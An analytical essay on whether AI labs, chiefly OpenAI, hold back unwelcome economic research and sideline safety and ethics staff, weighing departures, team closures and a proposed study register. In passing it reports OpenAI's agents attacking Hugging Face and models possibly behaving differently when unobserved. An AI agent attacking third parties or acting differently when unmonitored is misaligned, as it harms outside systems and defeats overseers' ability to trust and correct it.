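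In October 2024 OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team and moved the staff to other teams (Fortune, 2024). It put the economists under Ronnie Chatterji, its new chief economist. When it announced his appointment, OpenAI (2024) said it hoped his research would help policymakers and others "maximize the benefits of AI" while preparing for the challenges. It also expected the work to help OpenAI serve software developers and help businesses grow.

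The company's next advertisements put less emphasis on harm. OpenAI's *Senior Economist* (2025), from July of that year, describes a team "shaping the global conversation" about AI and the economy, and a job that includes helping to produce "thought leadership". The job still included finding out which roles and industries AI affects most, so OpenAI had not banned the subject, but the description of the role mentions neither harm nor inequality. Advertisements are weak evidence of a team's daily work, but they show how managers chose to describe the team to the economists they wanted to hire.

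Tom Cunningham left the team two months later. He had been an economist at Facebook and Twitter and an assistant professor in Stockholm, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*, and he co-wrote OpenAI's research on how people use ChatGPT. According to his public CV, he joined OpenAI as a data scientist in 2023 and moved to economic research in 2024, so he saw the team during its first year under Chatterji.

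WIRED reported on Cunningham's departure from OpenAI in December 2025. Four unnamed sources told the magazine that OpenAI had become more "guarded" about publishing work on AI's economic harms, and that at least two members of the team had left over it, according to Landymore. In a farewell message to colleagues, Cunningham wrote that the team faced a tension between doing rigorous research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. An outside economist who had worked with OpenAI told WIRED anonymously that the company was increasingly publishing work that portrayed its technology favorably.

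Some retellings went further than the message. Landymore accuses the company of "hiding the truth" in his headline, and in the article he calls the advocacy arm a propaganda arm. Cunningham reportedly described pressure on a team's purpose, which is a serious complaint but differs from saying that a manager buried a particular result. Neither eWeek nor Landymore identifies a finished study that OpenAI refused to release.

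OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team's analysis covers disruptions as well as benefits. In his message about solutions, sent shortly after Cunningham left, Kwon wrote that he did not think the company should avoid hard subjects.

The denial and the complaint could both be accurate, because a team can double its output and still withhold its least welcome results. Kwon's message is more informative than the spokesperson's statement because he wrote it for staff. It suggests that the leadership judged whether a finding was ready for the public partly by whether the company could do something about the problem.

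### Who managed the chief economist

WIRED also reported that Chatterji answered to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* describes Lehane as an expert in damage control who made his name working for President Bill Clinton. According to DigiconAsia, he also directed OpenAI's lobbying for federal AI rules that would override state rules.

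The 2025 advertisement lists the economist's department as Global Affairs, which supports this account, so the evidence for Lehane's role that year is fairly good. OpenAI later listed a similar vacancy under Finance, so the present arrangement is unclear.

If WIRED is right, OpenAI's economists worked under its chief advocate and faced the pressure that comes with that arrangement. This makes Cunningham's complaint more believable, but it doesn't show what happened to any particular study.

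### What the team published afterwards

The team's publications since 2024 mostly make OpenAI's products look useful. The ChatGPT study that Chatterji led came out in September 2025, the month Cunningham left, and OpenAI presented it as evidence that the product creates economic value. In December the company reported that AI saved its users 40 to 60 minutes a day. In a November 2026 study, described in EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time*, the team examined how more than 1,800 researchers used ChatGPT during a summer pilot. Those surveyed estimated that the work would have taken nearly twice as long without AI. OpenAI published the result alongside plans to give more researchers free access.

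These findings may all be true, but the estimates of time saved rely on people's guesses about how long the work would otherwise have taken, and they don't cover what employers did with that time. A company that had ten analysts last year and eight this year could still report a large saving per analyst.

WIRED's sources also said that OpenAI had cut back on work like its 2023 study of the sectors most vulnerable to AI, according to DigiconAsia. The list of publications fits that claim, but there are more innocent explanations for the pattern. In 2023 there was hardly any data on how people used language models at work, so economists had to estimate jobs' exposure to AI. Two years later OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users and could measure what they did.

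The good news may also reflect the economy. In a University of Chicago poll cited in Exame's *Empresas de IA estão contratando os melhores economistas do mundo* (2026), only 11% of leading economists agreed that AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over the next decade. Chatterji told central bankers in 2026 that the feared mass job losses had not happened, and the European Central Bank's own researchers had similarly seen no sign of large AI layoffs, 杨 reports in *AI会带来失业？*. If most sound studies would currently find little job loss, a team that published everything would still report mostly good news.

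However, his example was the number of software jobs, which had not fallen, although many people had predicted it would. Gizmodo cites early research that found serious damage to the job market for people starting their careers. Both findings can be true, because the total number of jobs can hold steady while the number for beginners falls. OpenAI's economists have data that might help to explain the difference.

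A shortage of resources could also explain some missing studies. Ten current and former employees said OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times article published in The Irish Times. Researchers had to ask senior executives for computing credits, and several people said that those outside the main language-model projects often got too little. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, replied that long-term research still took most of the company's computing power and investment. Neither the complaints nor his reply was specifically about economics. The article lists Cunningham among those who left over the change in strategy, but it also reports his view that the company was straying from impartial research.

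Researchers tend to publish less after moving into industry, even when nobody dislikes their findings. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) found in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* that AI researchers who move to companies publish less and patent more. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) estimate that moves to top firms result in about 1,000 fewer public AI papers and 2,000 fewer public papers in other areas of computer science each year. Neither study measured whether the missing papers were less favourable than the rest. Both labs in the invented example above would contribute equally to these totals.

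Since leaving, Mishkin has told Tiku that AI companies sometimes concentrate on a future in which they automate every worker, and neglect smaller changes that may already be happening, such as worse jobs or employers using AI as a reason to restructure. If she is right, the labs' choice of questions is biased, and publishing every finished study would not correct that.

What counts as unwelcome also differs between companies. OpenAI's critics look for evidence of job losses that the company may have held back. Anthropic's chief executive has repeatedly warned that AI could automate a large share of office work, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused the company of using fear to win favourable regulation, as eWeek recounts. A study showing that the danger was small would suit Anthropic's sales staff but embarrass its leadership, so the company may sometimes find a reassuring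 result harder to publish than an alarming one.

Since the dispute, OpenAI has brought in more outside researchers. In June 2026 it launched the Economic Research Exchange to support independent research on AI's effects on work and business (covered in Republic World's *OpenAI Wants Economists to Study AI's Real Impact on Jobs and Businesses*). The first group has 14 projects, by economists at universities such as Chicago, Berkeley and Yale. OpenAI also has three part-time "economists in residence" and three visiting graduate students. This is an improvement, because professors with permanent jobs are harder to intimidate than staff. But OpenAI does not say in its description of the programme whether it can delay or stop their papers, which is the term that matters most here. Anthropic published its grounds for review when it ran its own pilot, and OpenAI could do the same.

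The non-profit OpenAI Foundation is also planning its own economics group. Its *Head of Econ Lab* describes a small team, part of an initial $250 million commitment, that would work out what happens to the economy if AI matches people at most valuable work. The group would at least be some distance from the company's lobbyists, although the Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's success.

OpenAI probably became more reluctant to publish some economic research with negative findings. A named economist with first-hand knowledge complained about the team's direction, several other people gave WIRED a similar account, and the reported chain of command would have encouraged such reluctance. But nobody has publicly produced a sound study that OpenAI blocked because of its result. Confidentiality agreements might explain that, but so might milder pressure, in which economists stop proposing certain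 papers after a few discouraging meetings.

### The paper that ended Timnit Gebru's job

At Google, by contrast, a 2020 dispute did involve a specific paper. Timnit Gebru, co-leader of the company's ethical AI team, had written it with colleagues and linguists at the University of Washington. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* warned about the energy that large language models consume, the prejudices they absorb from their training text, and people's habit of mistaking fluent writing for understanding. Google was already using such models in its search engine. After Gebru and her co-authors submitted the paper to a conference, managers told her to withdraw it or remove Google employees' names.

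Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, gave the company's account in an email to staff. He wrote that the authors had allowed reviewers only a day when the rules required two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru said she would leave unless Google met several conditions, including telling her who the reviewers were, and the company accepted her resignation.

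Gebru says she did not resign. By her account, she offered to discuss a leaving date if Google could not meet her conditions, and the company ended her employment immediately while she was on holiday. Google also objected to an email she had sent to a group of colleagues criticising its treatment of women and minorities. Some Google researchers also disputed Dean's description of the review, saying reviewers usually checked papers for confidential material and left the literature review to the conference.

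Dean's scholarly criticisms were a poor reason to withdraw the paper, even if they were fair. Conference referees judge whether a paper overlooks earlier work, and they accepted this one. If company reviewers apply a higher academic standard to a paper because it criticises an important product, they are selecting papers by their findings, even if every comment is correct.

Reuters reported later that month that Google had introduced an additional review for "sensitive topics" earlier in the year. A senior manager had told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in another paper, on recommendation systems. That instruction is more direct evidence of pressure on findings than anything public about OpenAI's economists, because it concerned the wording of an identifiable draft.

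Google failed to keep Gebru's argument from the public. The dispute had already made the paper famous when the conference published it in March 2021. Its acknowledgements mention authors whose employer had required them to remove their names. Google could not order the paper's university co-authors to withdraw it, but their involvement did not protect Gebru's job.

### Secrecy at DeepMind and a director's criticism

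Competition has since given Google another reason to restrict papers. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made its publication review stricter and could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. The newspaper's sources were current and former researchers, mostly technical staff. But a review for competitive secrets can also hold up a policy paper that compares rival models.

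The embargo alone is not very troubling, because a fixed delay based on a paper's subject applies equally to good and bad results, and six months is short enough for the findings to remain useful. More worryingly, some of the newspaper's sources said DeepMind was reluctant to publish results that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors' products. One former researcher also said DeepMind had stopped a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on OpenAI. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked work on security flaws. The company pointed to the hundreds of papers it publishes each year, but as with OpenAI's reply, that number does not show what went unpublished.

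Helen Toner's 2023 dispute with Sam Altman was over a director's criticism of OpenAI and did not involve company review. Toner sat on OpenAI's board and worked at Georgetown University. Georgetown published *Decoding Intentions*, her paper with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels on how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. The paper compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, which had delayed releasing its own chatbot to avoid adding to the rush that ChatGPT had set off.

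The New York Times reported that Altman told colleagues he had reprimanded Toner over the paper. He thought it could hurt the company during a Federal Trade Commission investigation, and that any criticism from a board member "carries a lot of weight". Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis. She later said that Altman had misled other directors to get her off the board.

Altman's concern was partly reasonable, since a regulator could well quote a director's words. But Toner's board governed a non-profit with a duty to humanity, and judging the company's conduct was arguably part of her job. Altman could not stop the paper and did not control Toner's salary. An employee who heard how he reacted to a few critical pages in a think-tank report might reasonably have concluded that she had less protection than Toner.

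### Claims about unnamed companies

The broadest recent allegation comes from Brad Carson, a former president of the University of Tulsa, who told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers their new employers in the technology industry had forbidden them to publish. He did not blame the companies, which he said are "not in the business of truth-telling", and compared them to an oil company that would not let its staff write whatever they liked about climate change.

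If Carson has the drafts, he has better evidence than most critics. But he declined to name the companies, so no one can ask them for their reasons. A draft might have contained confidential data or been of poor quality. Carson also chairs a political fund that Anthropic and employees of leading AI firms have backed, which gives him a stake in debates about the industry.

The hope of a job at a lab might discourage outside researchers from writing papers that labs would not welcome. A lab's list of rejected drafts would not show this effect, because the papers were never written. Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, told Tiku that most people on his old floor at MIT could imagine working for Anthropic one day, and that this can narrow what they study and recommend. The pay makes this plausible. Exame reports that AI labs pay about $300,000 a year for relatively junior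 posts and up to $925,000 for senior researchers.

The economists who recently joined the labs may also make them more open. Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation that studies AI and workers, expects the professors Anthropic and Google hired in 2026 to push for the release of more data. But she worries that public debate will lose them if they can't speak freely, because few other experts know the subject so well and have the public's trust. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, a Nobel laureate, told MIT Technology Review that he hoped the companies did not want economists merely to promote their views, according to Exame.

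### A public register of studies

Most of this argument is hard to settle because outsiders don't know how many studies a lab begins, which a public register would show. When an economist got permission to use the data, the lab would post her research question, the type of data, the main outcome she planned to measure and the expected completion date. It would later record whether she had published the study, was still working on it or had abandoned it, and who had made that decision and why. Medical researchers already register clinical trials before they start, partly so that others can see when results go unpublished.

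Even a bare count of completed studies would help. Suppose readers learned that the invented lab, which published nine favourable and three unfavourable papers, had completed 20 studies. The favourable share could be anywhere from 45% (9 of 20), if all eight unpublished studies were unfavourable, to 85% (17 of 20), if all eight were favourable. Readers would then know how uncertain the published figure of 75% was. An outside auditor who read the eight drafts in confidence could replace the range with a single number, though people would still argue over which studies counted as favourable.

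Economists try many quick queries that lead nowhere, and registering each one would make the useful entries hard to find, so companies should probably have to register a project only once it has staff and a dataset. Some titles would reveal product plans, but the company could keep those entries sealed for a year, provided that an auditor could see them immediately and publish the number of sealed entries.

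Managers could still avoid an awkward registry entry by refusing a project before it is registered. A log of refused proposals, open to the same auditor, would show some of these cases. It would not include projects that economists never proposed because they had learned to expect a refusal, so interviews with current and former staff would still be necessary.

A deadline would address much of Kwon's argument about solutions. The company could have 90 days after receiving a finished draft to prepare a response, correct errors and remove information about subjects on a published confidentiality list. After that, the author could release the paper. If Kwon's staff had a retraining plan by then, they could publish it the same day.

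Investigating the dispute at OpenAI would require reviewing past work. The company could commission a governance audit of the economic research team's drafts and proposals since October 2024 without publishing any of them. It would also have to release Cunningham and his former colleagues from any confidentiality duty that kept them from telling the auditor which studies to look for.

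## Whether dissolved teams and departures show that staff were sidelined

Outsiders rarely see the papers a lab holds back, but they usually find out when it closes a team or a well-known researcher leaves. Critics often cite departures from OpenAI as proof that the company has stopped listening to the people who study its effects. They are alleging *sidelining*, which means removing a person's or team's influence on decisions without dismissing them. Sidelined researchers may well resign, but so may researchers whose advice the lab followed, and some sidelined researchers stay for years because their shares have not vested.

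### Five explanations for an exit

If a researcher who studies how a lab should release its models resigns three months after the lab closes her team, she may have objected to the company's decisions. Or she may have had no quarrel with anyone but lost the work she came to do. A non-profit may have offered her a job in which she could do more good. The company may have reorganized for practical reasons and given her a manager or a task that did not suit her. She may also have left for the reasons people leave any employer, such as health, money or boredom.

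| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | She names a decision she opposed, and she objected to it before she left | She names no decision and recommends the company to others |
| Loss of the team | She leaves after the closure, and nobody takes over her projects | She had decided to go before the closure |
| Better work outside | She soon takes up the outside work she described | She joins a rival lab in much the same role |
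| Reorganisation | Her projects continue under a named manager, with similar staff and powers | The projects stop, or the new manager has less say over launches |
| Ordinary turnover | People in unrelated departments leave at a similar rate, and the company fills her post | Exits cluster in one field, and the posts stay empty |

More than one of these can be true of the same person, and none is quite the same as being sidelined. An adviser can get a full hearing from the chief executive, lose the argument and resign over it. A reorganisation can unintentionally sideline a researcher, for example by removing her from the meeting where managers decide on launches.

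The best evidence that a researcher was sidelined would date from before she left. A memo in which she complained that she no longer saw launch plans would be more reliable than a farewell post, because people who are leaving have reasons to distort the truth. Many need references and still own shares in the company, so they write politely. Others are about to start an organisation whose purpose depends partly on the lab's failings, which gives them a reason to overstate those failings. Outsiders hardly ever see such memos, so they have to rely on whether the company filled the post, who took over the projects and what the person did next.

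Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 is an example of good evidence that staff were sidelined. Leike, a technical safety researcher, co-led the Superalignment team. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he had been disagreeing with the leadership. Members of his team separately said that senior managers had refused requests for computing power before he left, so his stated reason fits a specific dispute over resources. The evidence about governance and policy researchers is mostly weaker.

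### AGI Readiness

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, and the company disbanded his team, AGI Readiness, at the same time. He said he wanted more time for research and more freedom to publish it, wanted to be less biased, and felt he had done much of what he set out to do. He had already told the executives and the board a fair amount about the gaps in OpenAI's preparations, and he thought he could do more for the rest of the world's readiness from outside. He found it hard to say which reason mattered most.

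Most of this suggests that he left because he could do better work outside OpenAI. He described the post as essentially his dream job, thought some limits on publishing were reasonable, and still recommended OpenAI to others. He also considered recent additions to the board a step in the right direction. He probably would not have written all that, even out of politeness, if he thought the leadership had sidelined him. He then did what he had said he would do and set up a non-profit that presses labs to meet high safety standards, according to 莊's Taiwanese news report *OpenAI再失一名元老*.

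Brundage's third reason, that he had already given his advice, is harder to interpret. He may have meant that the company was acting on it or that there was no point in repeating it, but he did not say which.

Brundage's resignation also doesn't explain why the team closed, since OpenAI could have appointed another head instead of dividing up the staff. He worked with Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at the company, to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a new team that Achiam was building.

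Rosie Campbell resigned several weeks later and linked her decision to Brundage's departure and the end of the team. She had joined in mid-2021 to help set up safety policies for the service through which developers use OpenAI's models, and had then worked closely with Brundage on policy research. Her subjects included tests for dangerous capabilities, the governance of AI agents, and whether digital minds could be sentient. In a farewell message to colleagues, she praised the company for having supported this "neglected, slightly weird kind of policy research", but said she no longer saw a place for herself to continue it there.

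Campbell also wrote that some of the previous year's changes had unsettled her, and that she could pursue the mission more effectively elsewhere. Her message therefore supports three reasons for leaving, namely disagreement, the loss of her team and the chance to do better work outside. The loss of the team is the most concrete of these, and she was describing it to colleagues who knew what jobs were available. Unlike Brundage, who apparently chose to leave a job he still had, Campbell had lost the job she wanted when the team closed.

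Steven Adler, a safety researcher at OpenAI, left in the same period. He announced his departure in January 2025 and warned that the labs' race towards AGI was a very risky gamble. He objected to the whole industry's speed, which a more influential policy team at OpenAI could not have fixed alone.

### Mission Alignment and the chief futurist

Sam Altman announced the Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024, the day Mira Murati said she was leaving as chief technology officer. By February 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the team and moved its seven employees elsewhere in the company, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported. Achiam received the title of chief futurist.

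Accounts of the closure differ on the team's purpose, so it is difficult to say what OpenAI lost. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, says the company formed the team to keep models safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values, while OpenAI called the closure a routine reorganisation. Data Phoenix quotes the company's more modest description of the team as "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the mission and AI's effects.

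If OpenAI's description is right, the team had little formal power to lose. But OpenAI had a reason to understate the team's role after closing it, and Brundage had handed the team some of his projects, so the team probably did more than explain the mission, at least at first.

The strongest claim of sidelining appears in Chinese business news. 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, writes that the new post was an empty title and that Achiam lost the right to review products before launch. 徐 (2026), in *OpenAI权力洗牌*, reports that analysts saw a promotion in name but a demotion in substance. Neither names a source, and it is unclear whether Achiam ever had a formal right of review. If he did, losing it would be close to the definition of sidelining. A copy of the 2025 launch procedure would show whether he had that right.

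Achiam described the new job as studying how the world would change in response to AI, and planned to work with Jason Pruet, a physicist at OpenAI. According to 莊, Achiam also worked closely with Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, on government regulation that would fit the company's mission. That connected him to the people who lobby for OpenAI, but it doesn't show whether he could change a product.

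He announced his departure in early July 2026, after less than six months in the post and nearly nine years at the company. He said he had no particular reason, had been thinking about leaving for a long time, and felt the moment was right. He argued that the world now knew what AI could become, so people could also pursue safe AGI outside the most advanced labs.

A sidelined executive might have written the same mild farewell, but Achiam had shown that he was willing to annoy powerful people. As a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit, he testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" in 2018 when he asked whether building AGI at Tesla would come at the expense of safety. Colleagues later gave him a golden donkey trophy to encourage him to keep asking such questions. His farewell is therefore some evidence that he was not sidelined, though it is easier to defy a departing founder at 26 than to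 criticise one's employer shortly before it goes public.

### An ethics post left empty

Chloé Bakalar left OpenAI that same month, and the company did not announce it. She had joined as AI ethics lead in August 2025, after six years at Meta, where she was chief ethicist. The Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* cites a person familiar with her role who said she was the only dedicated ethicist at OpenAI and had no replacement. Her work covered ethical approaches to model development, how people interact with AI, and debates over machine consciousness.

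OpenAI replied that "AI ethics doesn't live with one owner or team" and that several research teams deal with ethical questions as they build models. Bakalar declined to comment on her exit, but she had made a similar point at a conference, saying that ethics was everyone's responsibility and that an AI developer should never have just one person as its moral centre.

She presumably did not mean that it should have none. A researcher who spends one hour a week on ethics can catch an obvious problem in her own project, but is unlikely to produce a careful study of machine consciousness. Campbell worked on a closely related question until late 2024. OpenAI has therefore lost two people who studied whether AI systems might have experiences that matter morally, and it has not said who, if anyone, is now paid to study the subject.

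Nothing public shows why Bakalar left. She may have had a better offer or a private reason. The empty post is more informative than her exit, because OpenAI chose whether to hire a successor.

### Two people who named their objections

Zoë Hitzig, an economist and research scientist at OpenAI, announced in The New York Times in February 2026 that she had resigned because the company had begun putting advertisements in ChatGPT. Tech Brew (2026) reports that she compared OpenAI's course to Facebook's and said users had entrusted the chatbot with an unprecedented "archive of human candor". OpenAI promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig worried that it would break these promises once its income depended on advertising.

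Hitzig's departure clearly shows disagreement, because she named a decision and left when it took effect. It is weaker evidence of sidelining, since managers may have considered her argument carefully and decided that they needed the money. But she also wrote in the essay that OpenAI seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer, which is closer to what Campbell described.

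Within weeks of resigning from OpenAI, Hitzig joined the Anthropic Institute, so she evidently objected to OpenAI's choices and not to working inside a lab. Anthropic has also lost staff over principle. Mrinank Sharma, a technical safety researcher, left Anthropic in the same week that Hitzig resigned. He planned to study poetry, and wrote that he constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most".

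David Robinson's departure in October 2026 bears more directly on governance work. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* gives his title as Safety Transparency Lead. He worked in the Safety Systems group, but his main task was deciding how to tell the public about models that others had built and tested. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

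In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson argued that OpenAI's culture was broken. The company releases a product, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, a method it calls "iterative deployment". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson wrote that this method "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. His main example was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July.

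He asked for AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields, such as nuclear power and aviation. He also asked for researchers to develop the science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much more capable ones. He considered staying to fight for a different approach, but thought the pace of work made that nearly impossible.

Robinson's complaint suggests that he could write 12 safety reports, with real responsibility for what they said, and still be unable to slow a launch. A report that comes out with a product describes risks that the company has already decided to accept. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes the essay at length, and none of the passages accuses a manager of the more obvious interference of cutting a finding from a safety report.

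OpenAI answered that it was working with more external evaluators and was monitoring models in real time to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. It also said that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had done both that summer and autumn, but Robinson's criticism was that it slows down only after something goes wrong.

### The company's explanation

OpenAI's general defence is that it has moved safety and ethics work closer to decision-makers. Mark Chen made this case best in his memo to staff about the July 2026 merger of safety and research. He wrote that the company was training models much faster and had shortened its release cycles, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026).

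Chen and Robinson agreed that the pace had made safety work harder. Chen concluded that safety staff should join the researchers earlier, while Robinson concluded that the company should change its pace and culture. Both could be right, since safety engineers can do more if they hear about a model early in its training, but even then they have little time if the training is short.

Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, left during this reorganisation. The Free Press Journal (2026) links his exit to it and notes that he stated no disagreement over safety. Saachi Jain took over as interim head. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* notes that OpenAI also kept its Head of Preparedness, so the company had not abandoned safety work.

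Defenders can also point out that OpenAI was losing people across the business. In April 2026 it lost Kevin Weil, who ran science products; Bill Peebles, who ran the Sora video app; and Srinivas Narayanan, who ran technology for business customers. Barret Zoph, the head of enterprise sales, left in June, five months after returning to the company. Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, announced in the second week of August that they were leaving.

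Some of these exits had nothing to do with principle. Kate Rouch left as marketing chief to focus on recovering from cancer, and Fidji Simo gave up her full-time role as Altman's deputy because of a chronic illness, according to Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026), a Mexican news report. In Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, a source said the company was clearing out underperforming leaders and should have done so long before.

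Money probably contributed to the departures as well. *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* (Forlini, 2026) cites two former employees who said that many colleagues, including some below management level, had made about $10 million each by selling shares back to the company. Someone with $10 million can afford to retire, start a company or resign on principle, so some of the people who leave in a wave after a share sale may have wanted to leave for years.

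The comparison with commercial staff is limited evidence in OpenAI's favor, because the company employs far more people to build and sell products than to study ethics. In the first eight months of 2026, at least eight product and business leaders left or gave up full-time roles, compared with five prominent people in safety, ethics or governance: Hitzig, Achiam, Heidecke, Bakalar and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams. If Bakalar was the only ethicist, her department lost its entire staff.

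OpenAI seems to have treated sales, products and model safety as functions that somebody must always run, and the futurist's and ethicist's work as optional. It named Dali Rajic as Dresser's successor when it announced her exit, and its president, Greg Brockman, took over Simo's responsibilities. Heidecke got an interim successor. But the company announced no new chief futurist when Achiam resigned, and the Financial Times' source said nobody had replaced Bakalar.

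### How much one resignation proves

Ordinary turnover produces many departures that look significant. Suppose 15% of a company's staff leave each year. A given researcher then has a 72% chance of staying for two years (0.85 × 0.85) and a 28% chance of leaving in that time, even if the leadership follows all her advice. A journalist who tracks ten such researchers should expect about three to leave within two years, and there is a 96% chance that at least one will.

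A researcher's departure is still some evidence that she was sidelined. Suppose half of sidelined researchers leave within two years, compared with 28% of the rest, and a reader initially thinks a particular researcher is as likely to have been sidelined as not. If she leaves within that time, the reader should become 64% confident that she was sidelined. Even if 80% of sidelined researchers left, the figure would rise only to 74%. A resignation should make outsiders ask questions, but they would need to learn something about her work to be confident about whether she was sidelined.

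Groups of exits can be more informative. Fortune (2024) lists eight safety researchers, including co-founder John Schulman, who left OpenAI around the same time as Leike and Ilya Sutskever or in the following months. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former colleague, estimated that summer that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and about 16 remained. At 15% annual turnover, a group of 30 would lose four or five people in a full year, but this one had apparently lost 14 in less time.

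Ordinary turnover is a poor explanation for losses on that scale. But the departures don't show that OpenAI sidelined all 14 people, because colleagues often follow one another to a new employer, and rival labs were hiring. The count also came from a critic, and most of those who left were technical staff. To calculate the same figure for policy researchers, we would need a list of everyone who had worked on policy and when they left, which OpenAI could easily compile.

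### Where the work went

Even staff lists would not show whether anyone continued the work. OpenAI has usually said that it moved people or responsibilities to other teams, so assessing its account requires knowing what those teams did next.

| Team or post | What changed | Where the work went | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Research, once part of AGI Readiness | Moved in October 2024 | The chief economist; OpenAI says the research has since expanded | Whether work on harms got as much attention |
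| The rest of AGI Readiness | Broken up in October 2024 | Several teams, with some projects going to Mission Alignment | Which projects anyone finished |
| Mission Alignment | Disbanded by February 2026 | Seven staff to other teams; Achiam to the futurist post | Which teams they joined and what they now do |
| Chief futurist | Vacant from late July 2026 | Perhaps partly to Strategic Futures, Dean Ball's new policy team | Whether Ball's team took over any of Achiam's work |
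| Ethics lead | Vacant from July 2026 | Research teams in general | Who has paid time for it |
| Safety Systems | Moved under the research division in July 2026 | Mia Glaese, with Jain as interim head | Whether safety staff can still delay a launch |

The economists are the best evidence that OpenAI did not sideline staff, because they moved as a team and the company says their work grew. But Tom Cunningham complained about the team's direction when he left. Even if every researcher stays, a new manager can end a line of research by asking the team to answer different questions.

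Research on how prepared OpenAI and the world are for far more capable AI has been much less settled. It belonged to AGI Readiness until October 2024, when some of it went to Mission Alignment. Achiam kept working on at least the general subject when he became futurist. Ball joined on 6 July 2026, the same week Achiam announced his exit. If Ball's Strategic Futures team is a successor to that work, the subject has been assigned to four teams or roles in 21 months.

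徐 sees the coincidence as a sign that OpenAI was replacing safety idealists with Washington insiders. That may be partly true, given Ball's time at the White House, but he must have agreed to join well before Achiam's announcement. It would also be odd for a company that wants no policy research to create a new policy team. It looks more as though OpenAI still wants this research but keeps changing its mind about who should do it and what it is for.

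Such instability can have ordinary causes. OpenAI has grown so quickly that Robinson, after three and a half years there, called himself one of its longest-serving employees. Companies growing that fast often reorganize all kinds of work, and OpenAI also gave up its Sora app. Showing that it treats governance teams unusually badly would require comparing how long each of its teams lasted.

Teams built around one person are also fragile. Superalignment closed in May 2024 when both its leaders left, ten months into a planned four years, and AGI Readiness ended when Brundage left. This explains the end of Mission Alignment less well, because OpenAI closed that team after about 16 months while Achiam was still there. Safety Systems continued after its leaders left. OpenAI promoted Heidecke when Lilian Weng left in 2024, and appointed Jain when Heidecke left.

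Repeated team closures harm research even if each has a sensible reason. They discourage long studies and break up the working relationships that ethics staff rely on. Researchers also learn that a reorganisation can end their work without anyone disputing their findings. A manager who disliked a result could even use a reorganisation to hide the real reason for ending the work.

The closures are therefore better evidence than the resignations, but they support a narrower charge than critics often make. They show fairly well that OpenAI has not given long-range governance research a stable place in the company, but not that it closed a team because of what the team found. To help outsiders tell the difference, OpenAI could list each closed team's projects, with the new owner of each and its status a year later. When Brundage left, for example, he hoped to publish a paper with OpenAI on a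 scale for measuring levels of AI, which his team had been developing. The list would show who took on that paper and whether they finished it.

### Microsoft, Meta and the teams that lasted

Two older cases at larger companies resemble OpenAI's closures. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped product designers apply the company's responsible AI principles. It had about 30 members in 2020, when a reorganisation moved most of them to other teams and left about seven. Microsoft laid off the rest in March 2023, while cutting 10,000 jobs across the company. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to work on generative AI products. Both companies said that they remained committed to responsible AI and that other staff would continue the work.

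The evidence about motive is much stronger for Microsoft. Journalists later reported on a recording of a 2020 meeting in which an executive told the team that senior leaders were putting great pressure on him to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. He gave this as a reason for the reorganisation. His remark shows that speed influenced the decision, but not that anyone objected to a finding. No comparable recording has emerged about AGI Readiness or Mission Alignment.

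Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, set up in 2019, and was still publishing yearly reports on responsible AI in 2025. The office writes internal rules and reviews sensitive uses of AI, so product teams depend on it. Former members of the Ethics and Society team said their job had been to show designers how to apply those rules. The company could drop that work without leaving any formal step undone. This may be why Microsoft kept the office and not the team, though it is hard to be confident from a single company.

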